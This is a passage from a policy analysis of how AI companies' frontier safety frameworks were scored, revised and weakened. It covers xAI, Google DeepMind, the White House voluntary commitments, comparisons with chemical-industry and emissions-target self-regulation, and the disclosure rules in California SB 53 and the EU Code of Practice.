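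### xAI and Google DeepMind in 2025

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the quality of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. These are harsh standards for a young industry, and the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. But the scores are relevant to judging how much was lost when commitments weakened, because most companies had promised rather little to begin with.

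Two companies revised their frameworks while the scoring was under way, and both lost marks for it.

| Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test its safeguards | It "may also provide" outside experts with unredacted publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate | The same threshold, measured against "historical rates", with no number |
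| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does |
| Google DeepMind | It will update its safety arguments as it tests and learns more | It may update them "if deemed necessary" |

Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its danger thresholds, as Zhu points out, but it removed a number from them, which seems to make them less precise. Google may have had a good reason, for example that nobody could measure a doubling reliably, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

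xAI's history is more troubling because of its timing. In February 2025 it published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July it released its Grok 4 model, which exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks, and it did so without the model card, a summary of test results, that its framework had led people to expect. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds. The February document was openly a draft, and a company may change its mind before it finalises a policy. Still, xAI dropped a limit just after its main product had passed it. There is no evidence of what its managers were thinking.

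Later versions alternately strengthened and weakened xAI's commitments. Zhu's records show that in December 2025 xAI committed to releasing a system only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK, and planned to add thresholds based on other tests. In June 2026 it replaced this modest requirement with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable. xAI explained none of its revisions, so outsiders can assess them only from the texts.

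### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised. Fifteen companies made the eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang and colleagues broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. A company scored a point only if it had published enough evidence itself by 31 December 2024.

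The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had had only five months to act on its commitments, scored lowest with 13%. Every company published something about what its models could do, which it would probably have done anyway to sell them. Companies scored much lower on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. No company scored the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

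These scores measure disclosed compliance, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. A zero means that the company had not published proof, which most of the commitments did not require. A company may also have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Wang and colleagues assessed companies at a single point in time, so the scores can't show whether companies were getting better or worse, or whether the promises changed what they did.

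Some high scores are also misleading. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because half the companies made no products that generate them and passed automatically. The average for the eight companies that made such products was 84%. Much of the difficulty in scoring came from the wording of the promises, since it is not obvious what would count as "advancing privacy". Two researchers scored every question separately, disagreed on about a quarter of them, and then settled the final scores with their colleagues.

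The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. Membership may have helped them comply, or large companies with a public reputation to protect may be more likely both to join and to publish. The chemical industry provides better evidence of what an industry body can do.

### Chemical plants and emissions targets

American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 to repair the industry's reputation after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. Members of the trade association agreed to follow codes on matters such as pollution and safety. At first the programme had no outside certification and no penalties for members that performed badly.

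It was reasonable to predict either that peer pressure and shared norms would gradually pull every member up to the standard, or that companies would join for the reputation and do little, since the whole industry suffers when one firm has an accident. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists the ways such a scheme can fail. Heavily polluting firms have the most to gain from joining, members can relax once they are in, and everyone can benefit from a good reputation that others work to maintain.

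King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested both predictions against pollution data and found that members did not improve faster than chemical firms outside the programme. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. By some later estimates, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 7 to 9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution by this measure was falling by about 6% a year across all plants, so members would have lost more than a year's progress. Those estimates depend on which plants are compared, so the evidence that membership had no benefit is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

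The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry was nevertheless getting cleaner overall, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The industry replied that it had since replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme "with third-party verification". That was a sensible answer to the criticism, but it concerned security, while the research was about pollution.

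Company climate targets show what can happen when a commitment's deadline arrives. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed about a thousand companies that had set emissions targets for 2020. Roughly six in ten met their targets and one in ten missed them. For the remaining three in ten, the targets disappeared and the companies did not report whether they had met them. The press covered hardly any of the failures, although companies had earned favourable attention when they announced the targets.

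On this evidence, companies in other industries also often drop commitments quietly, though most that set a measurable target met it. In both comparisons, researchers could check what companies did as well as what they said, because chemical plants report their emissions to the government and companies can count tonnes of carbon. But there is no comparable figure for how safely a company trained an AI model.

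### What the law requires when a framework changes

Safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary in California and the European Union. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the enacted text, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model above a set amount of computing power to publish a framework and comply with it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, after any "material modification", publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

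That is a real change, because until 2026 a company that ignored its framework broke no law. But the state does not decide what the framework should promise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the approach as "very light-touch" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies must disclose. Legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns. At its February 2026 revenue, Anthropic would earn $1 million in about 40 minutes.

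SB 53 therefore discourages companies from breaking their promises but does little to discourage them from rewriting those promises. It may even encourage companies to promise less, since the attorney general could now enforce every firm commitment in a framework. Microsoft described its less frequent reviews as aligning with "regulatory obligations", apparently treating a legal minimum as a reason to do less than before.

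It is also unclear which of Anthropic's documents the law protects. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, which closely follows the wording of SB 53. If that is the framework Anthropic must obey, a promise that appears only in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy may have no legal force. Anthropic lists the changes to the compliance document, but Zhu found that it had removed the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders cannot check the list against them.

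The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each updated safety framework within five business days, with a changelog describing "how and why" the framework changed. Each company must also assess its framework at least every twelve months, including any occasions when it failed to follow it. An updated framework must be at least "state-of-the-art", which might give officials grounds to object to a serious weakening.

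Companies have to give the public only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the code is optional, since a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A signatory can also withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, though the Act would still apply. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin only in August 2026, so there is little experience of how strictly it will interpret these requirements.

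A company could satisfy both sets of rules with the kind of vague line that Zhu counts as partly announced. The strict rate was 60% in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and has been 67% in those completed since. With only three revisions before and five after, the increase can't show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign yet that it helped. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, or to publish a redline. This would take almost no effort, since any word processor can compare two versions of a document. The AI Office already receives the full texts from signatories and could do the comparison itself.
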